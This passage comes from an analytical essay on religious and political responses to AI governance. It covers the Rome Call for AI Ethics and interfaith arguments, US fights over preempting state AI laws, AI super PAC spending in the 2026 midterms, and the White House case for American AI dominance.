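Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. They included Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, according to Catholic News Service's *North Star*. Sixteen more religious leaders signed in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park in July 2024. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith among the religions that took part.

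The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) notes that 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religion, and concludes that the Call is now "representative of most people on the planet". This doesn't follow, because a leader can sign without asking anyone. Rabbi Ari Berman, in an article quoted by the ethics blogger Currier, wrote of the honour of "representing the Jewish people" in Hiroshima, but Jews have no procedure for choosing such a representative. The signatures do show that people from very different traditions can accept the same six principles, which is easier when the principles are this general.

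Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce have also joined. Neither they nor the two founding companies are among the six signers of the White House accord, so several of the main frontier developers have not joined the Call. The most recent addition is a cooperation agreement between the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, dated 16 November 2026 and announced on the Rome Call website.

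### Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu arguments

People who accept the same principles can still disagree about how fast AI should develop and who should control it. The writers and speakers below argue from their own traditions, but none speaks for a whole religion.

Daniel Nevins, an American rabbi, wrote an opinion on AI that the Conservative movement's committee on Jewish law approved in 2019. He asked whether people are liable for what autonomous machines do on their behalf, and placed the responsibility on humans. This rests on the duty to prevent one's property from causing harm. In the rabbinic law of damages, the owner of an ox that gores another ox at first pays half the loss. Once the ox has a record of goring and the owner knows it, he pays the full amount. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose own tests had revealed a danger would owe more than one that had no warning.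 This is a good argument for liability and public incident reports, but compensation would be impossible if a disaster left nobody to pay it.

In *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965), Joseph Soloveitchik, a leading Orthodox rabbi, connected human dignity with mastery of nature. He thought people who were helpless against plagues lacked dignity, and that people gain it by building hospitals and discovering treatments. An accelerationist could use this argument to say that a law keeping a medical AI from patients would harm their dignity as well as their health. Leo, by contrast, doesn't make dignity depend on ability. Soloveitchik also thought that mastery was only half of human nature, and that the other half called for humility before God.

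The Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah, who presides over the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, has revived the idea of an alliance of virtue. In the traditional story, a powerful man in Mecca took a merchant's goods and refused to pay. Several clans swore to defend any victim of injustice, whoever the wrongdoer was, and forced the man to settle. Muhammad joined this pact before Islam began and later praised it. The Faraday Institute (2024) describes a consultation that sought ethical frameworks for AI that fit bin Bayyah's New Alliance of Virtue. The pact is a good precedent for a pledge that crosses religious lines, but the clans enforced it, whereas the AI pledges are voluntary.

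The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists Amana Raquib and Junaid Qadir among Muslim academics working on AI. Their paper with two colleagues, *Islamic Virtue-Based Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proposes a framework that judges AI by the *maqasid*, the purposes of Islamic law, which traditionally include protecting life, intellect and property. A well-known maxim of that law holds that preventing harm takes priority over gaining benefits. Applying it to AI would probably mean requiring proof of safety before release. But delay can also cause harm, and the maxim doesn't determine which harm is greater.

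The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom starts from the Buddhist aim of ending suffering. In a 2021 essay for MIT Technology Review, he argued that people should use facial recognition only if they can show that it reduces suffering or promotes well-being. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a technology, much like the precautionary principle that Andreessen attacks.

Other writers who draw on Buddhism are more hopeful about building powerful AI. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), which the G20 Interfaith Forum also lists, Thomas Doctor and colleagues measure intelligence partly by how far an agent's concerns extend. A dog cares about what happens nearby, while a person can care about strangers decades from now. A bodhisattva, who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, has the widest concern. Doctor and colleagues recommend this vow as a principle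 for designing more intelligent systems. If they are right that intelligence and compassion grow together, very capable AI is less frightening than most people think. However, a system could have a vast goal, such as filling the galaxy with copies of itself, and no compassion. Developers would need evidence that a system had really acquired the vow, and good tests for that don't yet exist.

Speaking about AI at a panel in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the Indian Hindu leader Chinmay Pandya said that technology reveals what humanity can do, while faith helps to determine what it ought to do (Muslim Council of Elders, 2026). He called for "collective stewardship", guided by both technical and ethical knowledge. A steward looks after something on behalf of others and answers to them for it, so the idea supports public oversight of AI companies. It does not specify who decides when the stewards disagree.

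Stewardship also corrects a possible misuse of dharma (duty), another Hindu idea. In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna to do the duty of his position without attachment to the results. The historian James Hijiya argued in 2000 that Oppenheimer read the poem this way when he built the atomic bomb and left its use to statesmen. An AI engineer could use the same reasoning to leave safety to the government. But if stewardship is collective, nobody can hand over responsibility so completely.

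### What companies and religious leaders agreed in 2026

On 30 April 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, as CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that also works on extremism and human trafficking, organised the roundtable. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) announced a third meeting for 13 October in Nairobi and later announced a fourth for 4 December in Singapore.

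The covenant does not exist yet. According to *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI*, a steering group will oversee a plan for one after a final summit in Abu Dhabi. The Geneva panel also ended without specific commitments, though its participants agreed that responsible AI requires a "global partnership" of governments, companies, religious leaders and others.

Anthropic has held its own consultations with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) describes one with Christians of several denominations. The company explained its models in simple terms, and the visitors gave their views on topics ranging from souls to chatbots for eight-year-olds. A philosopher who attended found the discussion rigorous. But Anthropic said the purpose was to learn "how good character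 actually forms", which concerns how its models behave, not whether to release them.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's independent Oversight Board, told Fauria that AI "mixes it all up, and therefore makes sense of none of it". An average of Soloveitchik's and Leo's ideas of dignity, for instance, would be a view that neither man held. The anthropologist Webb Keane worries that companies treat religion as a rule book. That description fits religions based on scripture better than those centred on ritual, so consultations that look for rules will favour scriptural religions.

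### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

The case for pledges is that shared norms usually come before law. Legislators can regulate something more easily once people agree on what is wrong with it, and a company that has publicly endorsed a principle will find it awkward to oppose a law based on that principle. *New regulation of the European Union on artificial intelligence* describes how the European Commission's proposed AI law incorporated earlier ethical norms. But those norms had many sources, so little of the credit belongs to the Rome Call.

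There is also less agreement than the pledges suggest. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) examined 116 documents on AI ethics and found no principle common to all of them. Most shared some general ideas, but they differed sharply on what to do in practice, which a law has to specify.

Critics fear that pledges give companies moral cover. When the Call appeared, Fortune (2020) predicted that critics would call it vague and say it lacked enforcement. It noted that Microsoft and IBM belonged to another ethics body, the Partnership on AI, which some critics accused of weakening regulation. At the Geneva panel, Brian Patrick Green, who represented the Vatican, warned against "ethics washing", or using ethical talk to look good. Another speaker, Alessandra Sala, said organisations are more likely to adopt ethical AI when they see its value to them. If so, voluntary pledges will work worst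 where good conduct is expensive, so law matters most in those cases.

The Call's sponsors say that signing places a real burden on companies. Yet IBM says it had already proposed the six principles in its own code. When Cisco joined, the academy's president praised its "already present corporate commitment", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). Companies that already agree with a pledge are the most likely to sign it, so their good behaviour afterwards is weak evidence that the pledge works.

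Facial recognition is a better test, because it is the Call's only example of a technology that may need new regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after they signed, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. But Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its system in the same week. All three acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which explain the timing much better than the Call does.

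The Call's signers also disagree about binding law. In 2023 Microsoft supported government licences for the most capable AI models, and IBM opposed them.

An older pledge shows how a religious leader can use a voluntary code to push for stronger measures. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, wrote a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa under apartheid. Signers promised desegregated workplaces and equal pay, and a consulting firm graded their progress. Critics said the code gave companies a respectable excuse to stay. Congress nevertheless put a similar code into its 1986 sanctions law. Sullivan had also warned that he would call on the companies to leave if apartheid had not ended by 1987, and he did so when the deadline passed.

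The Rome Call does not grade its signers or set them a deadline. A newer Christian and Jewish effort may do slightly better. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens summit moves AI ethics from principles to action*, its supporters have launched Moral Compass, a programme that aims to "convene, train and measure". The Pontifical Academy for Life could go further by publishing each signer's record and naming a date after which it would campaign for law instead. The Rome Call's 2020 text already allows for such a campaign, since it calls legal regulation "absolutely indispensable" in some cases.

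## American Christians and the fight over blocking state AI laws

Congress wrote a code like Sullivan's into law, but it has passed no such law for AI, and states have passed their own instead. In July 2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. AI companies and the White House have tried several times to block such laws. Some of the resistance has come from conservative Christians, who are among Trump's most loyal supporters. Others build AI for a living and see the work as a calling from God.

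### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulates AI, without putting federal rules in place of those laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known about the clause.

Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, but every clause has to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have had to hold off on AI regulation for ten years, though they could have kept their laws by turning down the money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their states' AI laws and disliked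 the threat to popular internet grants.

Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Sam Altman told Cruz that he could hardly see how OpenAI could follow "50 different sets of regulation". But most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against the moratorium, PBS reported.

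Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared the moratorium would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it from ten years to five and exempt certain laws, according to Inside Privacy, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

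The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost. The ban's opponents also had different reasons. The Democrat Maria Cantwell defended state consumer protection laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025). Republican opponents talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, and The Markup (2025) quotes Greene as saying "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now". A senator could reject a ban that offered no federal rules in place of state laws and still want a national law that did.

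### The executive order of December 2025

That autumn, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and gave up. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses five main instruments:

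| Instrument | What the order calls for | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court | Judges decide whether the laws stand |
| Broadband money | States with "onerous" AI laws lose funds left over from building networks | Federal law may not allow the condition |
| Other grants | Agencies consider making states promise not to enforce such laws while they receive the money | A state can refuse the grant |
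| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | The commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override state ones | Congress gave it power over communications, not AI models as such |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The commission explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" | A policy statement is not a law |

The order also told two White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. Their draft had to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and a state government's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so they don't seem to fully answer Blackburn's objection. The task force may still sue over a child-safety law, and the federal government may still withhold money because of one.

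The FTC's theory is the most ambitious. The order's example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it says might force a model to produce false results so that protected groups fare equally. Suppose a lender's model predicts that one group will repay less often, and the law makes the lender adjust its decisions. The lender has changed which borrowers it accepts, but it has not necessarily told anyone anything false. The theory would work better against a law that made a chatbot misstate a fact.

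### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No court has yet tested the theory on Colorado's law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but in May 2026, before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thought the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were not the only cause, because Colorado's governor already had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

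In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The White House also pressured legislators directly. It urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia made AI money an issue in his campaign and said he would pursue AI policy in the state Senate.

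Congress has moved away from a blanket ban on state AI laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years and put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws.

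In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws stand. The federal minimum wage works this way, since a state may require employers to pay more but not less. AI rules are harder to compare than wages. If the federal rule demanded a detailed incident report within 15 days and a state demanded a short one within 24 hours, a court would have to decide whether the state's rule was stronger. As of early December, no preemption statute has passed, and in January the question goes to a House with a Democratic majority.

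### Fifty sets of rules

The best argument for preemption concerns democracy as well as cost. Companies sell the same AI model in every state, so a California rule that delays its release also delays it for patients in Texas. Those patients had no vote in California, but Congress represents people in both states. The executive order makes a legal version of this argument, saying that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

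Courts may not agree, since in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. The democratic argument also supports a national law more than it supports a moratorium on state rules. Texans can ask Congress to replace California's rule with a better one, but the moratorium would have left people in both states without any rule.

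The order says that fifty different state regimes are hardest on start-ups. If each state's paperwork cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $5 million. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but more than the entire revenue of one that takes in $2 million. This assumes that every state imposes separate duties on small companies, but SB 53 exempts them from its heaviest duties. And if state laws differ without contradicting each other, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. Costs rise much more when one state requires what another forbids, but the order gives no example of this.

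Opponents of preemption point out that states can act while Congress is deadlocked. ChatGPT had been available for less than three years when the House voted for a moratorium that would have lasted until 2035. States can also make mistakes on a smaller scale than Congress and learn from one another. Andreessen praises this kind of trial and error in markets, yet he funds campaigns for a single national rule. He could reply that when a state experiments with rules for a national product, the effects reach other states. That is true of SB 53 but not of a rule for local schools.

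### The image of God and the case for limits

In Genesis 1, God makes human beings in his image and gives them dominion over the earth. Christians disagree about what that image is. If it is the power to reason, a machine that reasons better might seem to threaten human dignity. If it is the role of governing the world on God's behalf, the danger is that people will hand that role to machines. On a third view, it is people's relationship with God, which no level of machine intelligence could affect.

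The Southern Baptists, America's largest Protestant denomination, have tried to protect human dignity on all three views. In 2019 their public policy arm, then led by the theologian Russell Moore, published a statement of principles on AI. The statement predicts that AI will surpass many human abilities but denies that it will ever have the worth of an image-bearer. It also says that technology must not usurp the dominion God gave to humans alone, and that the public should help make AI policy rather than leave it to developers. In 2023 the denomination's annual meeting passed a resolution asking civic and industry leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with great care. These texts support some public regulation but no particular division of power between Washington and the states. They do not bind Southern Baptist churches, which govern themselves.

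In May 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, sent him an open letter. They wanted America to develop AI tools quickly, for instance to cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Many accelerationists could accept the first half of that request, but the same general model may be both a useful tool and an autonomous machine. A system that can plan and run a long search for a new drug already works with a good deal of autonomy, so telling the two apart requires testing what a model can do and whether people can stop it.

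Josh Hawley made a broader attack at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He argued that the AI revolution follows the ideas of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, and that this can't coexist with the American belief in the worth of the ordinary person. He wanted the law to reserve some work for humans, including driving. But nearly 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. On Hawley's own premise that every person bears God's image, there would be a strong case for self-driving cars that prevented many of these deaths. His concern for the dignity of drivers' work is reasonable, but it has to be weighed against the lives such cars could save.

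Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, accepts that transhumanism has a foothold in the industry but says that many people at AI companies share the Catholic Church's "pro-human vision". If he is right, Hawley's diagnosis fits only some developers, so it is a poor basis for a rule that covers them all. A well-meaning developer can also lose control of a model, so the case for testing doesn't depend on anyone's philosophy. The New Republic reported that another speaker at the conference, Geoffrey Miller, called AI developers "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith". Such language makes compromise as difficult as Thiel's talk of the Antichrist does.

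The biblical ban on idolatry gives Christians a different reason for caution about AI. In Isaiah 44, a man cuts down a tree, burns half of it to cook his dinner, carves the rest into a god and asks it to save him. The prophet condemns worshipping the wood but not using it as fuel. By analogy, a Christian may use AI to check a spreadsheet but should not expect it to abolish death or give life meaning. This is a serious warning about how people think of AI, but laws can do little to change how people think. A legislature could ban companies from selling chatbots that pose as God, but it could not stop people from trusting ordinary ones too much.

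By September 2026 some Christians were also worrying about loss of control. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Russell Moore (2026) asked why nobody seems to care when AI executives agree that their systems are almost beyond human control. The same week, the Christian broadcaster CBN News said in the headline of *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026) that the executives all thought AI was developing dangerously fast. A company that admits its own product is dangerous is usually believable, but the admission is weaker evidence from an AI company than from a car maker, because AI companies also attract investors by saying how powerful their systems are.

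That month, the Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and children, signed a secular letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories ask for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to do more. The letter doesn't mention God or the family, which probably made it easier for conservative and progressive groups to sign together, and a senator of any faith can judge its reasons. By contrast, Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has invoked Christ's crucifixion to argue that governments destroy families. Companies can harm families too, so concern for the family does not by itself favour either side.

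### Vocation and the case for building

Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril and an ally of Thiel, sees his work as part of "God's command to bring his Kingdom to earth". The idea behind this is vocation, Martin Luther's teaching that God calls people to ordinary work as well as to the priesthood. On this view, a cobbler who makes good shoes serves God by serving the neighbour who wears them. In a 2022 essay, *Choose Good Quests*, Stephens and Markie Wagner urged successful founders to work on hard, important problems instead of easy, profitable ones. An engineer who believed this and could use AI to cure a disease would feel a duty to start without delay.

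Anduril takes its name from a sword in *The Lord of the Rings*. J. R. R. Tolkien, a devout Catholic, thought that people make things because they are made in the image of a Maker. On this reading of Genesis, invention expresses the image of God. Tolkien also warned against using machines to dominate other people's wills, which a maker of autonomous weapons has particular reason to consider. Luther faced a similar question in 1526, when he asked whether a soldier could be saved. He said yes, but told soldiers to refuse to fight in a war they knew to be unjust, which suggests that a calling can justify a kind of work without justifying every job within it.

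Stephens's wife, Michelle, co-founded the ACTS 17 Collective, which evangelises among technology workers and hosted Thiel's San Francisco lectures. The name stands for "Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society" and also refers to the Bible chapter in which Paul goes to Athens, is upset by its idols, and reasons with its philosophers in their own terms. The chapter is a good model for a mission to Silicon Valley. Paul also tells the Athenians not to think that God resembles anything made by human skill, a warning that would be especially relevant to people who hope to build a godlike AI.

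Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until December 2024, now helps lead Gloo, which sells technology to churches. He has compared AI to the printing press, which spread the Bible during the Reformation, and wants Christians to shape AI early. Gloo has also developed a test of how well AI models support human flourishing, including faith. Gelsinger has described his life's mission as making technology that improves everyone's life and would "hasten the coming of Christ's return". Thiel shares his religion and enthusiasm for technology, but wants a restrainer to delay the end of the world.

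Gelsinger's hope won't persuade anyone who does not expect Christ to return, though people of any faith can value a model that translates well into a rare language. More importantly, a sense of vocation is not an argument against regulation. A Christian surgeon may feel called by God and still need a licence. A Christian builder who opposes a particular state law has to show, with the same evidence an atheist would need, that it stops good work without preventing enough harm.

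### What the polls show

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want rules for AI. In April and May 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, and 9 per cent chose speed. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

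These figures are weak evidence of what evangelicals think. White evangelicals make up about 30 per cent of Republican voters. If all other Republicans chose the rules in Gallup's poll, only 30 per cent of white evangelicals need have done so to produce the total of 79 per cent, but all of them could have. To find out whether the Southern Baptist resolution reflects what ordinary churchgoers think, a pollster would have to ask about religion and report the answers by religious group.

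Support for rules also doesn't settle who should write them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey of likely voters in which more than 70 per cent wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. This fits floor preemption better than a moratorium. It also cites a December 2025 Navigator Research poll that found net support of 48 points for more regulation. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed, so this could mean 74 per cent against 26, or 58 against 10 with many people undecided.

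People may also favour a policy without caring much about it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) in June that he wasn't convinced AI was a top priority for voters. In November's NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two subjects, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on local electricity bills would count towards the 56 per cent even if they had no opinion on frontier models or preemption.

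### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards and $27.9 million from groups that want lighter rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts a much larger sum, over $180 million, in donations from AI companies and their leaders, some of it to groups that don't disclose their donors.

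| Group | Who is behind it | What it wants | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million) | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Alliance for a Better Future | A conservative group that supports AI | Republican allies of the industry | Its Senate candidates lost in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas |
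| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million) | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | Stronger rules, and to make AI money a liability | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by veterans of Democratic politics | To defeat candidates close to the industry | All six of its targets lost |

The last two groups had eleven wins out of eleven, but both counted Jon Husted, the Republican who lost in Ohio, so there were only ten different targets. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from the party. Public First supported candidates from both parties, so its record offers a rough way to separate the effect of money from that of party. Of the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and only one Republican in five did. Party seems to explain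 these results much better than AI money does.

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". The network had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, by Stan's account. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million, because trackers count such spending differently. Local voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped the Democrats win Congress. That is plausible, but the ballot measures weren't about state AI laws.

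The most direct contest over AI regulation was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who was already the favourite. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote for deregulation.

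Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent and plans to fight again in 2028. In July, Public First announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But most of the Republicans it supported lost in November, so when the new Congress takes up preemption, Public First will have fewer Republican allies than it hoped for.

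## The White House's argument from American leadership

The stated purpose of Trump's order against state AI laws is to sustain America's "global AI dominance". The administration defends most of its AI policy this way. Since February 2025, Trump, Vice President Vance and their advisers have argued that free societies will keep their way of life only if the United States leads in AI, and that regulation would endanger that lead.

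### From Paris to Shenzhen

Vance gave the first full version of the argument on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists Vance's four priorities: American AI should be the world's gold standard, governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should be free of ideological bias, and workers should benefit from it. He said that building power plants and chip factories would win the future and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not (The Washington Times, 2025). More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

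Vance ended by describing a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones. He warned that holding back on AI could change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He also conceded that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", a point Hodges (2025) noted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The comparison works for the misuse of AI but leaves out loss of control, because a sword cannot act against the person holding it.

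The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) promised "a new golden age of human flourishing" and more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen America's position abroad. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that America "must win the AI race" to stay ahead of every other country in wealth and military strength. But the plan also told the government to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling AI systems.

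Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are harder to reconcile. On 13 September he was not against some guardrails, according to *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In November he told *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Eleven days after that interview, in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that people must manage its "bad elements" very carefully.

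Trump consistently refuses any rule that he thinks would help China, while his estimate of the danger changes from week to week. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, suggests that Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. That may explain his anger, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true. His term ends in January 2029, so even someone who trusts him completely would need another safeguard for later models.

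### Four claims and what each requires

The argument from leadership combines four claims. A person can accept one and reject the rest.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Free societies need the most powerful AI to survive | AI decides wars and economic contests, and rough equality with a rival is not enough |
| The leading country sets the technology's values | Other countries adopt the leader's AI, and its makers' values survive in use |
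| Regulation is a form of foreign or elite control | The people who write the rules don't answer to the people who live under them |
| Workers gain from growth | AI increases the demand for human work, and a good share of the gains goes into wages |

The Cold War is some evidence against the claim about survival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and later built about as many warheads. Western Europe remained free anyway, so rough equality was enough in at least one contest over a decisive weapon. A supporter of the White House can answer that AI is different, because a country with a small lead could use its AI to build better AI and make the lead huge. That is possible, but developers would also be most likely to lose control of AI while it was improving itself very rapidly, so anyone who relies on this answer can't call that danger a hoax.

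On values, Vance warned about adversaries who use AI to "rewrite history, surveil users, and censor speech", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He was right to worry, because the chatbot that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. However, DeepSeek had let anyone download the model, and within weeks the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered such questions. Other companies could therefore change the values that DeepSeek had built into its model. American leadership in building the internet also did not bring free speech to China, whose government built a censored version of it.

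The Action Plan predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. If so, having the most users matters more than having the best model, and a cheap Chinese model could have more influence than a better American one. The plan therefore encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is less clear which American values those models would carry. On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. When a government decides what counts as ideological bias, its country's AI may come to reflect the values of the party in power.

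The claim about foreign control has some basis. In Paris, Vance complained that European rules burden American companies, and Americans have no vote in Europe. Europeans can reply that they regulate products sold in Europe, as the United States does at home. Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations just after leaders of more than 20 countries had asked for binding safety measures, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). But the objection to foreign or globalist control would not apply to a law passed by Congress, and most Americans tell pollsters that they want rules.

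In the version about elites, the White House blames Americans. Sacks describes a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Trump told the United Nations that "the very same people" who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years were now predicting it from AI. The 12-year figure comes from a misreading of a 2018 UN report on how fast emissions would have to fall. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI now come from people who run AI companies.

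Trump finds those executives baffling, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Industry leaders do sometimes ask for regulation, usually because it will hurt their competitors more. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, and smaller rivals complained that the law would protect its dominance. Vance raised this suspicion about AI in Paris, saying that when a giant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules benefit. That is a good question, but he and Trump can't both be right about the same rule, because a rule that bankrupts the leading companies doesn't protect them from competition.

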